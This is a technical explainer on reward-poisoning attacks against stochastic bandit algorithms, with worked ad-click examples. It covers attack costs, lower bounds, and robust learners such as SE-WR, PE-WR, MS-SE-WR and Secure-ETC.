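All of these attacks except the oracle attack and constant subtraction require the attacker to see clean rewards as well as choices. Such access is plausible in large systems. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* points out that separate modules often choose the arm, collect the reward and update the learner, so an attacker could intercept the data where the system matches each reward to the arm that produced it, or on its way to the learner.

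These costs assume that the attacker can keep going until the attack works. With a fixed budget, the outcome can depend on luck. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* tested LinUCB and Thompson sampling with 50 arms, 40,000 rounds and an attack budget of 150. On average, their regret was close to that of an algorithm designed to resist attacks, but it varied widely between runs, depending on whether the attack succeeded. In the worst two of ten runs, both had visibly linear regret.

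### What if rewards must stay between 0 and 1?

The attacks on UCB that change rewards the least in total rely on rewards that can take any value. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* acknowledges that its analysis doesn't cover bounded or discrete rewards. For example, a click is recorded as 0 or 1, so the attacker can't subtract 0.2 from it, and a recorded value of −5 would look like an error.

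The version of UCB in Zuo's paper shows how much this matters. Its confidence radius is 3σ√(log T / n), and for clicks σ is at most 0.5. If T is a million page views and the platform has shown A once, A's radius is about 5.6. One false reward of about −5.2 then pushes A's optimistic estimate below B's click rate of 0.4, which changes the reward by about 5.7 units. If rewards can't go below 0, A's average can't either, so the attacker must wait for the radius to shrink to 0.4. That takes about 195 showings. Half of them would have drawn a click, so the attacker must delete about 97 clicks.

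| | One million page views | One billion page views |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if rewards can be any size | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Cost if rewards lie between 0 and 1 | 97 | 146 |

The cost now grows as log T instead of √(log T). It remains tiny compared with the platform's loss.

A limited reward range helps the attacker in one respect, because the attacker can lower every non-target reward to the minimum without knowing any of the means. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* describes such an attack, adapted from work by Garcelon and colleagues. The click-deletion attack on ad A works the same way and requires no knowledge of the click rates or the noise level, as long as visitors sometimes click on B.

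If visitors never click on B, deleting clicks can at best make the two ads look equal. If the learner then shows both ads equally often, the attacker must keep deleting clicks from half of all page views. The attacker also has to make B look slightly better, which requires altering the feedback almost every time the platform shows B.

Suppose visitors click on A 10 per cent of the time and never on B. The attacker deletes every click on A and invents a click on B with probability ε. EXP3's guarantee of about 1,700 then limits the showings of A to about 1,700/ε. The attacker's total cost is at most

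1,000,000·ε + 0.1 × 1,700/ε.

This total is smallest, at about 26,000 false results, when ε is about 1.3 per cent. The platform still shows B at least 870,000 times and loses at least 87,000 clicks. For longer horizons, the number of false results grows as T^(3/4), slower than T but faster than EXP3's √T regret. An attack with total corruption of order R therefore exists for some bandit problems but not necessarily for all. The two-arm proof requires only one such problem, and it uses an example in which the false rewards stay within the allowed range.

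### Attackers who can only change stored data

Some attackers have to change stored rewards in a batch because they can't intercept them one at a time. Liu and Shroff consider a news site that chooses articles all day and updates its learner overnight. The attacker can change the stored rewards before the update, and wants the learner to choose a target article the next day with high probability. It looks for the set of changes that achieves this with the smallest sum of squares.

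For ε-greedy, the target's average must exceed every other average by a small margin. For UCB, the same must hold after each arm's confidence radius is added to its average. Both conditions are linear in the changes, so standard optimisation software can find the smallest attack. Liu and Shroff prove that a solution always exists when the changes can be of any size. Thompson sampling is harder because the probability that it chooses the target is an integral with no simple formula. Liu and Shroff replace the exact condition with a stricter one, which requires the sum of the probabilities that each other arm beats the target to be small.

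The attacker must know the stored data and the type of algorithm, and it can see the whole day's results before changing any of them. But by then the learner has collected a lot of genuine evidence. Suppose the platform showed A 9,000 times and B 1,000 times in one day, and each ad received its usual share of clicks. If the attacker wants B to lead by one percentage point and can only add or delete whole clicks, the smallest change is to add 110 fake clicks to B, which raises its total from 400 to 510, or 51 per cent.

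That works for one day. An ε-greedy platform then shows B nearly 10,000 times, and by the next evening B's genuine results have lowered its average to about 41 per cent. The effect lasts if the attacker instead deletes 990 clicks on A, which lowers A's average to 39 per cent. The platform then hardly shows A, so there are few new clicks to correct that average. The number of clicks the attacker must change depends on how often the platform showed A before the attack, which is why an attacker who can start with the first page view needs to change so few.

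### Attackers who can't see the learner's choices

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy studied an adversary that succeeds without seeing any of the learner's choices. This is possible against arm elimination, for example, because the algorithm rotates through the arms in a fixed order, so the attacker can delete A's clicks in every other page view.

An attacker who watches the platform can continue until A disappears, but a blind one must work out in advance how long that will take, which depends on the horizon and on B's click rate. If visitors clicked on B 20 per cent of the time rather than 40, the platform would need about 2,760 showings of each ad to drop A, instead of 690. A blind attacker who had planned for 40 per cent would stop too early, and A would recover.

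Not seeing the learner's choices matters more against BARBAR, EXP3 and Tsallis-INF. These algorithms have guarantees for the corruption model, where the adversary can't see the learner's current choice, so the guarantees also apply to an adversary that never sees any choices.

### Attackers who can only add fake records

Another limited attacker can add fake results to the platform's records but can't alter real ones. The natural measure of this attack is the number of fake results added, since C and C∞ count only changes to real rewards.

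Suppose the platform uses the version of UCB with radius √(2 log T / n), and the attacker adds 200 records of A with no click just after the platform has shown each ad once. Even if the one real showing of A drew a click, A's optimistic estimate is now about 0.38. B's optimistic estimate will very probably stay above its true click rate of 0.4, in which case the platform doesn't show A again in the million page views. An attacker who alters real results needs only about 86 deletions, because some of the real showings already end without a click, whereas an attacker who adds fake records must supply all the non-clicks itself. But the attacker who adds records doesn't have to wait for the platform to show A.

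Timing matters more for this attacker than the form of access. Once the platform has shown A 100,000 times and recorded 50,000 clicks, the attacker needs more than 25,000 fake non-clicks to lower A's recorded rate below 40 per cent. It would have to keep adding fake clicks on B indefinitely, because genuine showings of B would pull its average back down.

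## How large is the gap when the learner knows the budget?

A learner that knows the adversary's budget can wait for more evidence before it drops an arm. This keeps regret sublinear in both models as long as the budget is small compared with T. Some loss is still unavoidable, of order C∞ in the corruption model and KC in the attack model, where K is the number of arms.

### What a committed adversary can cost an informed learner

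In the corruption model, the lower bound on the learner's loss comes from Gupta and colleagues' adversary, which swaps the rewards of two arms with probability 1/2 in each round. If the arms' clean rewards are always 1 and 0, the adversary uses about C∞ of corruption over 2C∞ rounds, and the learner loses about C∞ even if it knows the budget.

Lykouris and colleagues give a simpler version, in which the adversary makes the good arm look as bad as the other for C∞ rounds. The learner loses only C∞/2, because the adversary uses a full unit of its budget in each of those rounds.

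An informed learner can nearly achieve this minimum. Gupta and colleagues outline an elimination method that works in epochs and, like BARBAR, draws its arms at random. In epoch m the learner estimates the mean of every surviving arm to within order 2^−m, then drops the arms that are clearly worse. Corruption can shift an arm's average by at most about 2C∞/N_m, where N_m is the length of the epoch. The learner therefore makes each epoch long enough to keep this shift small even if the adversary uses its whole budget there. In the additional rounds, it plays the arm that did best in the previous epoch.

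The paper gives the epoch length as order C∞ + 2^m·log(K/δ), which seems too short. If all the corruption fell in an epoch of C∞ rounds, it could shift an average by a constant amount, regardless of m. Estimating the averages to within 2^−m requires order C∞·2^m rounds, as well as order 4^m·log(K/δ) plays of each surviving arm.

With this correction, the corruption adds order C∞ to the usual regret, up to a logarithmic factor for the number of epochs. The previous winner is at most order 2^−m worse than the best arm, so playing it C∞·2^m additional times adds regret of order C∞. Once 2^−m is well below the smallest gap, the winner is the best arm and the additional plays add no regret.

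Suppose C∞ is 1,000 and a platform wants every ad's recorded click rate to be within 5 percentage points of the truth, ignoring sampling noise. An epoch of 40,000 page views is long enough for any number of ads. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 could put all its false results on one ad, and the platform doesn't know which, so each ad would need 20,000 showings, or 200,000 page views for ten ads.

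### Hiding one good arm among K

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves that no learner can avoid this factor of K in the attack model. The proof uses K versions of a noiseless problem. In each version, a different arm always gives a reward of ε and the other K − 1 arms always give 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the attacker changes its reward to 0. Each change uses ε of the budget C, so the budget lasts for C/ε plays of that arm. Until it runs out, the learner sees only zeros, so it behaves the same way in all K versions.

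Consider the first (C/ε)·(K/2) rounds. There aren't enough rounds for the learner to play more than half of the arms over C/ε times each. Now suppose the good arm is one of the others. The learner has played it at most C/ε times and has lost ε in every other round, so its regret is at least

ε·(C/ε)·(K/2 − 1) = C·(K/2 − 1),

which is of order KC.

With K = 10, ε = 0.1 and C = 50, the adversary can hide the good arm for 500 plays. In the first 2,500 rounds, the learner plays at least five of the ten arms no more than 500 times each. If one of those five is the good arm, the learner plays worthless arms in at least 2,000 rounds and loses at least 200.

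A closer count gives a larger loss. If the learner is deterministic and the run is long enough, the good arm can be chosen to be the last to reach 501 plays. By then the learner has played each of the other nine arms at least 501 times and has lost about 450, or (K − 1)·C. If the learner chooses randomly, nobody can know in advance which arm will be last. But if the good arm is picked at random, half of the other arms on average reach 501 plays before it does, so the expected loss is still at least about 225.

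These bounds do not depend on ε. The adversary needs less budget per play to hide a smaller reward, so it can hide the reward for more plays, but the learner loses less on each one.

A committed adversary with the same budget of 50 must plan to remove the 0.1 in every round, whichever arm the learner draws. Its budget runs out after 500 rounds, in which the learner can lose at most 50. If the learner draws all ten arms equally often, it loses about 45, and the adversary falsifies only about 50 observations.

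This comparison assumes that the learner picks arms at random. If it rotated through them in a fixed order, the committed adversary would know when the good arm would be played and could corrupt only those rounds. The good arm would then stay hidden for 500 plays, or 5,000 rounds, and the learner would lose 450.

A version of the lower bound was known before 2024. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proved that any learner, even one that knows the budget, can lose order dC in a linear problem with d features and d arms. Di and Gu point out that the arms in that proof are orthogonal. One arm's reward therefore carries no information about the others, so the problem is an ordinary bandit with K = d.

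### Arm elimination with wider confidence intervals

SE-WR (successive elimination with wide confidence radius) achieves regret of order KC plus the usual logarithmic terms. It is arm elimination with a larger confidence radius. After N plays of an arm, the radius is

√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N.

After each rotation, the learner drops any arm whose average is below the highest by more than twice this radius. Lykouris and colleagues introduced the wider radius for the corruption model, and *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* shows that it also works against an attacker.

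With probability at least 1 − δ, sampling noise never moves any arm's average by more than the square-root term. An attacker can change the sum of an arm's N observed rewards by at most C, which moves the average by at most C/N. Every arm's true mean therefore stays inside its interval. The top of the best arm's interval then can't fall below the bottom of another arm's, so the algorithm never eliminates the best arm.

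The table applies this rule to the two ads from earlier, with an attack budget of 1,000 and a million page views. The square-root term is still √(2 log T/N). The attacker deletes every click on A until its budget runs out, after about 2,000 showings of A.

| Showings of each ad | A's recorded click rate | B's recorded click rate | Lead needed to drop an ad, ordinary radius | Lead needed, wider radius |
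|---|---|---|---|---|
| 690 | 0% | 40% | 40 points | 330 points |
| 2,000 | 0% | 40% | 24 points | 124 points |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% | 11 points | 31 points |
| 54,600 | 48.2% | 40% | 4.5 points | 8.2 points |

Ordinary arm elimination drops A after 690 showings. With the wider radius, a lead of 40 points is far too small to drop A. A's record recovers as genuine results accumulate, and the platform drops B after about 54,600 showings. By then it has lost about 5,500 clicks, compared with nearly 100,000 for ordinary arm elimination.

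In general, an arm with gap Δ is gone after at most

36·log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 6C/Δ

plays. (The paper's own proof uses the constants 64 and 8, but the smaller ones also suffice.) Each play loses Δ on average, so the arm adds at most 36·log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 6C to the regret. The gap cancels in the second term because an arm with a small gap takes longer to remove but loses less each time. Adding up over the arms gives regret of order

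Σ_i log(KT/δ)/Δ_i + KC.

No algorithm can do much better, because the first term has the same order as the best possible regret on genuine rewards and the second matches the lower bound.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* presents this as an improvement on the original bound, in which each arm contributed C/Δ_i instead of C. Lykouris and colleagues' theorem for arm elimination with the wider radius does divide C by the gap, but they remark later in the paper that the division is unnecessary there.

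SE-WR is deterministic. The C/N bound holds wherever the attacker puts its changes, so the proof still works when the attacker knows what the learner will play.

SE-WR is deterministic, so in the corruption model an adversary that commits before seeing the learner's choice can predict it and do as much damage as an attacker. SE-WR's guarantee there is therefore of order KC∞. A learner has to draw its arms at random to reduce this to order C∞.

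### Guarantees that hold for any gap

The bound for SE-WR divides by the gap, so it is useless when a gap is close to zero. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* therefore adds a stopping rule to form SE-WR-Stop. Once the learner has played each remaining arm a set number of times, it stops eliminating arms and rotates through those left until the end. By then, any bad arm that remains has a small gap, so playing it loses little reward.

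The paper analyses two stopping points, measured in plays per remaining arm:

| Stop after | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| T/K + C·√(T/(K·log(KT/δ))) | √(KT·log(KT/δ)) + KC |
| T/K | √(KT·(log(KT/δ) + C)) |

√(KTC) is larger than KC whenever KC is less than T, even though it grows more slowly with C. With ten arms, a million rounds, a budget of 1,000 and δ = K/T, the first bound is about 27,000 and the second about 101,000, ignoring constants. The second bound is useful mainly as a component of algorithms for an unknown budget.

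The first bound holds without the stopping rule. For any threshold ε, arms with gaps below ε add at most εT to the regret in total, and by the earlier calculation the remaining arms add at most order K·log(KT/δ)/ε + KC. Setting ε to √(K·log(KT/δ)/T) gives the first bound for plain SE-WR. According to the paper, SE-WR should do better in practice because SE-WR-Stop may stop before it has removed some inferior arms.

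### A randomised learner with a similar guarantee

The paper also omits ExpRb when it states that the only earlier robust algorithm for ordinary bandits under attack was one by Zuo. ExpRb, the randomised algorithm by Yang and colleagues, dates from 2020, and its guarantee for a known budget covers attackers that see the learner's choice.

EXP3 fails because a false reward moves an arm's estimate by up to 1/p times the change, where p is the probability of playing that arm. ExpRb compensates by adding a bonus to the observed reward when it plays an arm at a lower probability than ever before. If q is the previous lowest value, the bonus is

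γ·(1 − p/q),

with a maximum of 1, where γ is the assumed budget. Dividing by p turns this into an increase of γ·(1/p − 1/q) in the estimate. From one record low to the next, the intermediate terms cancel. Starting from q = 1, the increases add up to γ·(1/p − 1).

An attacker with budget C can lower the arm's estimated total by at most C/p over the same period. If γ = C, the bonuses offset all but C of this reduction. When the maximum of 1 applies, ExpRb lowers its record of q only partway, so the arm earns the rest of its bonus on later plays.

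The bonuses also make bad arms look better than they are. For each arm, the bonuses add up to at most about C·log(1/q), and ExpRb's minimum exploration rate keeps q from becoming extremely small. Di and Gu give the resulting regret as order √(KT log K) + KC·log T. The corruption term again has a factor of K, although this learner randomises. ExpRb's guarantee grows as √T even when the gaps are large but, unlike SE-WR's, it also holds when an adversary has fixed the clean rewards in advance.

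### The price of protection when nobody attacks

SE-WR cannot detect whether an attack is happening, so it always waits for enough evidence to rule one out. In the two-ad example, ordinary arm elimination drops B after about 11,000 showings and loses 1,100 clicks. With an assumed attack budget of 1,000, SE-WR needs about 41,400 showings to drop B and loses 4,100 clicks, even if every result is genuine. The actual attack in the table raised the loss to 5,500 clicks, so most of it came from the precaution.

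The learner doesn't need the exact budget. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves its guarantees for any upper limit on C, and *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) makes the same point about an algorithm for a broader class of reward models. An overestimate is safe but can lead to large losses. If the platform assumed a budget of 10,000, it would show B about 253,000 times and lose 25,300 clicks even with no attack.

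Underestimating the budget can lead to linear regret, though SE-WR tolerates some error. An attack with budget C changes the difference between two averages by at most C/N, and the elimination rule allows for 2C/N, so SE-WR keeps the best arm under attacks of up to twice the assumed budget. With an assumed budget of 1,000, an attacker can get A eliminated by falsifying about 2,800 results, if it deletes every click on A and invents a click whenever a visitor ignores B.

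SE-WR is robust even though the earlier theorem applies to it. Under that theorem, an attack with a budget of order R succeeds, where R is the regret the learner guarantees without an attack. But SE-WR's wider intervals raise R to at least order KC, so the theorem guarantees success only for attacks whose budgets may exceed the one SE-WR was built to withstand.

The theorem also limits how good a robust learner's regret guarantee can be when there is no attack. An attack budget of 2R was enough in the earlier two-arm proof, so a learner that withstands a budget of C must have a no-attack regret guarantee of at least about C/2.

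The loss grows in proportion to the number of arms. Suppose the platform has ten ads, and visitors click on A 50 per cent of the time and on each of the others 40 per cent. Any of those nine ads could have the same record if its true click rate were 60 per cent and an attacker deleted one click in three. This takes 0.2 deletions per showing on average, so a budget of 1,000 lasts for 5,000 showings. If the platform gave up on the ad sooner, it would lose many clicks whenever the attack was real. It therefore has to show each of the nine ads about 5,000 times. If there is no attacker, this loses 500 clicks per ad, or 4,500 in total.

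In the corruption model, a learner can avoid nearly all of this extra regret. The two-copy method of Lykouris and colleagues uses its slow copy so rarely that its regret on genuine rewards is of the same order as ordinary arm elimination's. The regret bound of Tsallis-INF grows only with the corruption that actually occurs.

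## How large is the gap when the learner does not know the budget?

A learner that knows the attack budget C can choose exactly as much protection as it needs. SE-WR, for example, widens its confidence intervals in proportion to C and loses additional reward of order KC. If the learner doesn't know C, it must decide in advance how much reward to give up for protection it may never need.

Not knowing the budget adds little regret in the corruption model, as the bounds for Tsallis-INF and for Hu and Chen's algorithm, BARBAT, show. In the attack model, no learner can have a comparable guarantee without knowing the budget.

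### Why the attack term must grow faster than the budget

When the budget C is unknown, a single formula must bound the learner's regret for every value of C, including zero. Suppose a learner is said to guarantee regret of at most (log T)² + C³. With no attack, its regret is then at most R = (log T)². The two-arm attack described earlier needs a budget of 2R to force regret of at least T/16. For a trillion rounds, 2R is about 1,530. The formula allows regret of about 3.6 billion at that budget, but the attack causes at least 62 billion, so the guarantee must be false. With a higher power of C, the same contradiction would appear at a larger T, because T eventually exceeds any fixed power of log T.

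*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* applies the same reasoning to guarantees of the form T^α + C^β, where α is at least 1/2 and less than 1. With no attack, regret is of order T^α, so a budget of order T^α can force linear regret. At that budget the formula gives T^α + T^(αβ). This is of order T only if αβ is at least 1, so

β ≥ 1/α.

A guarantee of the form T^α·C^β, with C at least 1, becomes T^(α+αβ) when the budget C is T^α. This exponent must be at least 1, so β must be at least 1/α − 1.

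The table shows the resulting trade-off for a million rounds, ignoring constants and the number of arms.

| Regret without an attack | Smallest possible attack term | Budget that forces linear regret |
|---|---|---|
| T^(1/2) = 1,000 | C² | 1,000 |
| T^(2/3) = 10,000 | C^(3/2) | 10,000 |
| T^(3/4) = 31,600 | C^(4/3) | 31,600 |

The case α = 1/2 matters most because no learner can guarantee regret below order √(KT) for all gaps, even on uncorrupted rewards. In this case, a budget of about 1,000 can ruin the learner's performance over a million rounds. In the corruption model, the same budget adds only about 1,000 to the regret, though EXP3's guarantee allows for 2,000.

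Including the constants changes these figures somewhat. For a learner with EXP3's two-arm guarantee of 1,700, the two-arm proof uses a budget of 3,400, and the learner loses at least 123,000.

### A larger guess buys more protection

The √T threshold applies only to learners whose regret without an attack is of order √T. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* suggested that a learner might withstand larger attack budgets by accepting more regret when there is no attack, and left the idea for future work.

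For ordinary bandits, SE-WR makes this possible when the learner runs it with a fixed guess G in place of the true budget. Up to logarithms, its regret is then at most √(KT) + KG for any attack budget C up to G. If G is T^(2/3) and K is fixed, this is of order T^(2/3). For larger attacks SE-WR may fail completely, but regret can't exceed T, which is then less than C^(3/2). The bound T^(2/3) + C^(3/2) therefore holds for every C. The same calculation works for any α, so every pair in the table is achievable.

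With this protection, the platform loses many clicks even when there is no attack. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000. In the earlier example, the platform lost 25,300 clicks by assuming a budget of that size.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* sets the guess G to √(T/K), which makes KG equal to √(KT). With ten arms and a million rounds, the guess is 316 and the regret is of order 3,160 for any attack budget up to 316. The paper compares this with an earlier bound by He and colleagues that is √K times as large. But the earlier bound also holds for budgets √K times as large, and SE-WR would have the same regret if its guess were raised by that factor.

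If the learner guesses a fixed budget of 316, it incurs the extra regret of protecting against that much corruption even when the real budget is 5, and it has no guarantee when the real budget is 1,000.

### PE-WR: a guess that shrinks as the evidence grows

PE-WR (phase elimination with wide confidence radius) starts with a cautious guess and lowers it over time. The method adapts an algorithm for linear bandits from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. PE-WR divides the rounds into phases, each twice as long as the one before, and in each phase it does the following:

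1. It plays all remaining arms equally often and computes their averages from this phase alone, so false rewards from earlier phases have no direct effect.
2. It drops arms by SE-WR's rule, with the current guess Ĉ in place of C.
3. It halves the guess. In the early phases, where halving from the initial value would still leave a guess above √(T/K), it uses √(T/K) instead.

For two ads and a million page views, there are 19 phases, numbered from 0. The guess is 707 through phase 8, then halves each phase until it reaches 1 in phase 18. The table uses the confidence radius √(2 log T/N) from the earlier examples. Its last column shows how many false results would make PE-WR drop ad A in that phase, ignoring sampling noise.

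| Phase | Showings of each ad | Guess | Lead needed to drop an ad | False results needed to drop A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 512 | 246 points | impossible |
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 | 83 points | 951 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 128 | 36 points | 937 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 20 points | 1,210 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 32 | 12 points | 1,835 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 16 | 8.4 points | 3,016 |

Without an attack, A's lead of 10 points lets PE-WR drop B at the end of phase 14, by which time showing B has lost the platform about 3,300 clicks. The best phase to attack is phase 11. If the attacker deletes 937 of A's roughly 1,024 clicks in that phase, PE-WR drops A for good after only 8,190 page views and loses nearly 100,000 clicks. The 937 deletions are consistent with the theorem's threshold of around 1,000.

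Like SE-WR, PE-WR is deterministic, so this attack needs the same budget in both models.

### Why losing the best arm late costs at most order KC²

PE-WR keeps the best arm with high probability while its guess is at least as large as the true budget. Later, the guess is too small and the attacker may make it drop the best arm. But by then each phase contains so many plays that a budget of C can barely change an average.

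Let L be the length of the first phase in which the guess is below C. Each remaining arm gets at least L/K plays, so the attacker can change the difference between two averages by at most KC/L. The confidence radius already covers sampling noise. So if PE-WR drops the best arm, an arm whose true mean is within KC/L of the best must remain.

Few phases are left at this point. The guess is about C and falls to about 1 by the end, so there are about log₂C more phases. Since their lengths double, they contain on the order of C·L rounds in total. The loss from having dropped the best arm is therefore at most of order

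(KC/L)·(C·L) = KC².

The attacker may later make the learner drop the best remaining arm too. Each time, the resulting loss per round is at most half the previous phase's limit, so these losses together change only the constant.

Suppose the attack budget is 20 and the two ads have almost equal click rates. The guess first falls below 20 in phase 14, when PE-WR shows each ad 16,384 times. If the attacker gets the better ad dropped in that phase, the other ad's click rate is at most 0.12 percentage points lower, so the learner loses at most about 1,100 clicks over the remaining 934,000 page views.

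PE-WR also loses reward by keeping bad arms for longer than necessary. Adding up these costs gives total regret, with high probability and up to logarithms, of order

√(KT) + KC².

The additional KC term disappears into KC² when C is at least 1.

### The factor K is also necessary

The lower bound β ≥ 1/α doesn't show how the attack term must depend on K. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* calls PE-WR's bound tight in K because another lower bound contains KC. That lower bound still allows a bound such as √(KT) + KC + C², which a short averaging argument rules out.

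Suppose one arm has mean 1/2 and the other K − 1 arms have mean 1/4, and the learner guarantees regret of at most R. It plays the worse arms at most 4R times in total, so at least one of them gets at most 4R/(K − 1) plays on average. Now suppose this arm's true mean is 3/4, but the attacker lowers it to 1/4 whenever the learner plays it. The learner sees the same rewards as before, so it behaves the same way. Each play of this arm uses 1/2 unit of budget on average, so the attacker needs at most 2R/(K − 1), and the learner loses at least 1/4 in nearly every round.

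For R = √(KT), this budget is of order √(T/K), the value of C at which KC² reaches T. A learner with the best possible regret on genuine rewards therefore can't keep the attack term below order KC² at every budget. With ten arms and a million rounds, R is about 3,160, and a budget of about 700 is enough to ruin the learner.

### MS-SE-WR: running many guesses at once

MS-SE-WR uses model selection, in which one algorithm chooses among several others according to how well they perform. It runs about log₂T copies of SE-WR-Stop, the version that stops eliminating arms after T/K plays of each. The copies use budget guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so there are 20 copies for a million rounds. If the true budget is 1,000, the best copy is the one that uses 1,024. In each round, the selection algorithm picks a copy at random, and that copy picks the arm.

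A copy with the right guess would have regret of order √(KTC) if it ran alone, but it learns only in rounds when the selection algorithm picks it. Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, analyse two selection algorithms that handle this differently.

EXP3.P is a variant of EXP3 that always gives each copy a probability of at least p. The right copy therefore runs at least pT times, and by the end its loss per round is about √(KC/(pT)). Over all T rounds this adds up to √(KCT/p), while guaranteeing each copy its minimum share costs another pT or so. Setting p to T^(−1/3) gives a regret of order

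√(KC)·T^(2/3).

With a million rounds, p is 1 per cent, so the 20 copies together use at least a fifth of the rounds, however they perform.

CORRAL lets a copy's probability fall much lower but raises the copy's learning rate each time it reaches a new low, so that the copy can recover quickly. In the regret bound this produces a credit of about √T/p, where p is now the copy's lowest probability. The net cost is

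√(KCT/p) − √T/p,

up to constants and logarithms. It is largest when 1/p is of order KC, where it equals order KC√T. CORRAL's regret is therefore at most of this order, however low the copy's probability falls.

The table compares the guarantees over a million rounds, ignoring K, constants and logarithms. A dash means the bound is no better than T.

| Attack budget | PE-WR | MS-SE-WR with CORRAL | MS-SE-WR with EXP3.P |
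|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 10,000 | 31,600 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 464 | 216,000 | 464,000 | 215,000 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 316,000 |
| 10,000 | – | – | – |

The CORRAL version matches the lower bound for guarantees of the form T^α·C^β with α = 1/2, but PE-WR's bound is at least as good whenever either bound is useful. The EXP3.P version has the best bound of the three once the budget reaches about T^(4/9), which is 464 for T = 10^6, and its bound remains useful for budgets up to order T^(2/3). Its regret without an attack is much higher, as the trade-off requires.

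Theorem 11 in the 2024 preprint of *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* swaps the bounds for CORRAL and EXP3.P. The exponents in Remark 12 differ from those in the theorem, although the crossover points it reports, T^(4/9) and T^(1/3), follow from the theorem's bounds. The 2025 published version gives the bounds as stated above, in agreement with Pacchiano and colleagues, and uses the same exponents in its theorem and remark.

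### Does the selection step withstand an attacker who sees the draw?

MS-SE-WR picks its copies at random, and this kind of randomness fails to protect EXP3 in the attack model. The selection algorithm scores each copy by importance-weighted rewards, so a false reward has the greatest effect on a copy that it rarely picks. The attacker sees only the arm, but the arm can reveal something about which copy was picked. For example, if the copies with small guesses have already dropped ad B, only a copy with a larger guess can show it.

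Pacchiano and colleagues prove their result for stochastic environments, where each reward is the arm's mean plus random noise. Their proof also wraps each copy so that it replays its own earlier policies at random, which makes its expected loss per round fall steadily. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* inserts SE-WR-Stop's bound into this result without showing that the result still holds under attack. The proofs of both published bounds for MS-SE-WR therefore have a gap.

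The gap looks repairable. The copy of SE-WR-Stop with a large enough guess can withstand C units of false reward wherever they fall, but the attacker might still be able to make the selection algorithm abandon this copy. The earlier table of planned changes gives an estimate of this risk. If the selection algorithm always picks the copy with probability at least p, the attacker's planned changes to the copy's rewards can total at most about C/p, and the regret bound rises by about the same amount.

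For EXP3.P, with p = T^(−1/3), the additional term is C·T^(1/3). This is no larger than √C·T^(2/3) when C is at most T^(2/3), and for larger C the original bound is useless anyway. For a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, the attack adds about 100,000 to a bound of 316,000. With CORRAL, the probability may fall much lower, but the credit of √T/p can offset an error of C/p while C is below order √T, up to logarithms. That covers every budget for which KC√T is less than T. These calculations suggest that the bounds still hold, but they are not a full proof.

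The paper's experiments don't settle the question. They used ten arms with click-like rewards, 200,000 rounds and attack budgets of 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000. With arm means evenly spaced from 0.9 down to 0.45, only the two versions of MS-SE-WR kept sublinear regret at a budget of 9,000. But ignoring constants, PE-WR's guarantee holds only up to a budget of about 140, and the EXP3.P version's only up to about 340. All the nonzero budgets were far above these limits, so the learners that did well must have benefited from a weak attack. The attacker used a strategy that was designed against UCB and doesn't target the selection step.

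### Paying for verified rewards

A learner that can check some rewards can escape these limits. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* lets the learner see the clean reward of the arm it plays in any round it chooses. A platform might do this by auditing a page view or by sending the result through a channel the attacker can't alter. Checks cost money, so the aim is to use as few as possible.

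The paper's simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward while it looks for the best arm. Once it has identified that arm with an error probability of 1/T, it plays the arm in every remaining round and ignores the rewards, so falsifying them has no effect. On average, its regret is of order Σ_i log T/Δ_i and its number of checks is of order Σ_i log T/Δ_i², whatever the attack budget.

If the platform finds the better ad by ordinary arm elimination, it needs about 22,000 checks in a million page views (2.2 per cent) and loses about 1,100 clicks. In a billion page views, it needs about 33,000 checks (0.003 per cent). An attacker would gain nothing by falsifying every unverified click.

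Secure-ETC has a small chance of never reaching the required confidence, in which case it checks every round. The paper therefore also gives Secure-UCB, which mixes checking with normal play and has guarantees of the same order. It also proves that if the number of checks is at most a constant (which depends on the arms) times (log T)^(1−a), for some positive a, an attacker can force the learner's regret to grow faster than log T.

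The paper also states that full recovery is impossible unless the number of checks grows in proportion to T. This seems to contradict the success of Secure-ETC, but the two results treat the gaps differently. Secure-ETC's number of checks is logarithmic when the gaps stay fixed as T grows. The impossibility result allows the gap to shrink with T. If the learner can make at most B checks and the attack budget is unlimited, there is a problem in which regret is at least of order

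T·√(K/B),

because B verified rewards can't distinguish arms whose means differ by much less than √(K/B). To bring this down to the usual √(KT), B must be of order T.

If each check reduces the reward by one unit, the learner has to balance the reward lost to checking against the regret. For a fixed number of arms, the sum of the two, B + T/√B, is smallest when the number of checks B is of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 checks in a million rounds. The total loss is then also of order T^(2/3).

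Secure-BARBAR combines a limited number of checks with BARBAR. It verifies the first B/K plays of each arm, and later prevents the arm's estimate from straying too far from the verified average. With two ads, 10,000 checks and 99 per cent confidence, the permitted distance is 2.3 percentage points plus one sixteenth of the ad's estimated gap. False rewards can therefore do only limited damage. Up to logarithms, the corruption term falls from K·C∞ to

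K·min(C∞, T·√(K/B)).

This guarantee holds only if the adversary commits before the draw. For an attacker that sees the choice, the paper sketches a similar method that requires the learner to know C, and leaves the case of an unknown budget open. A learner with B checks can still limit its regret by spreading them evenly over the arms and then committing to the arm with the best verified average. Its regret is then at most about B + T·√(K/B), up to logarithms, whatever the attacker does. How to improve on this when the attack budget is unknown but small remains an open problem.

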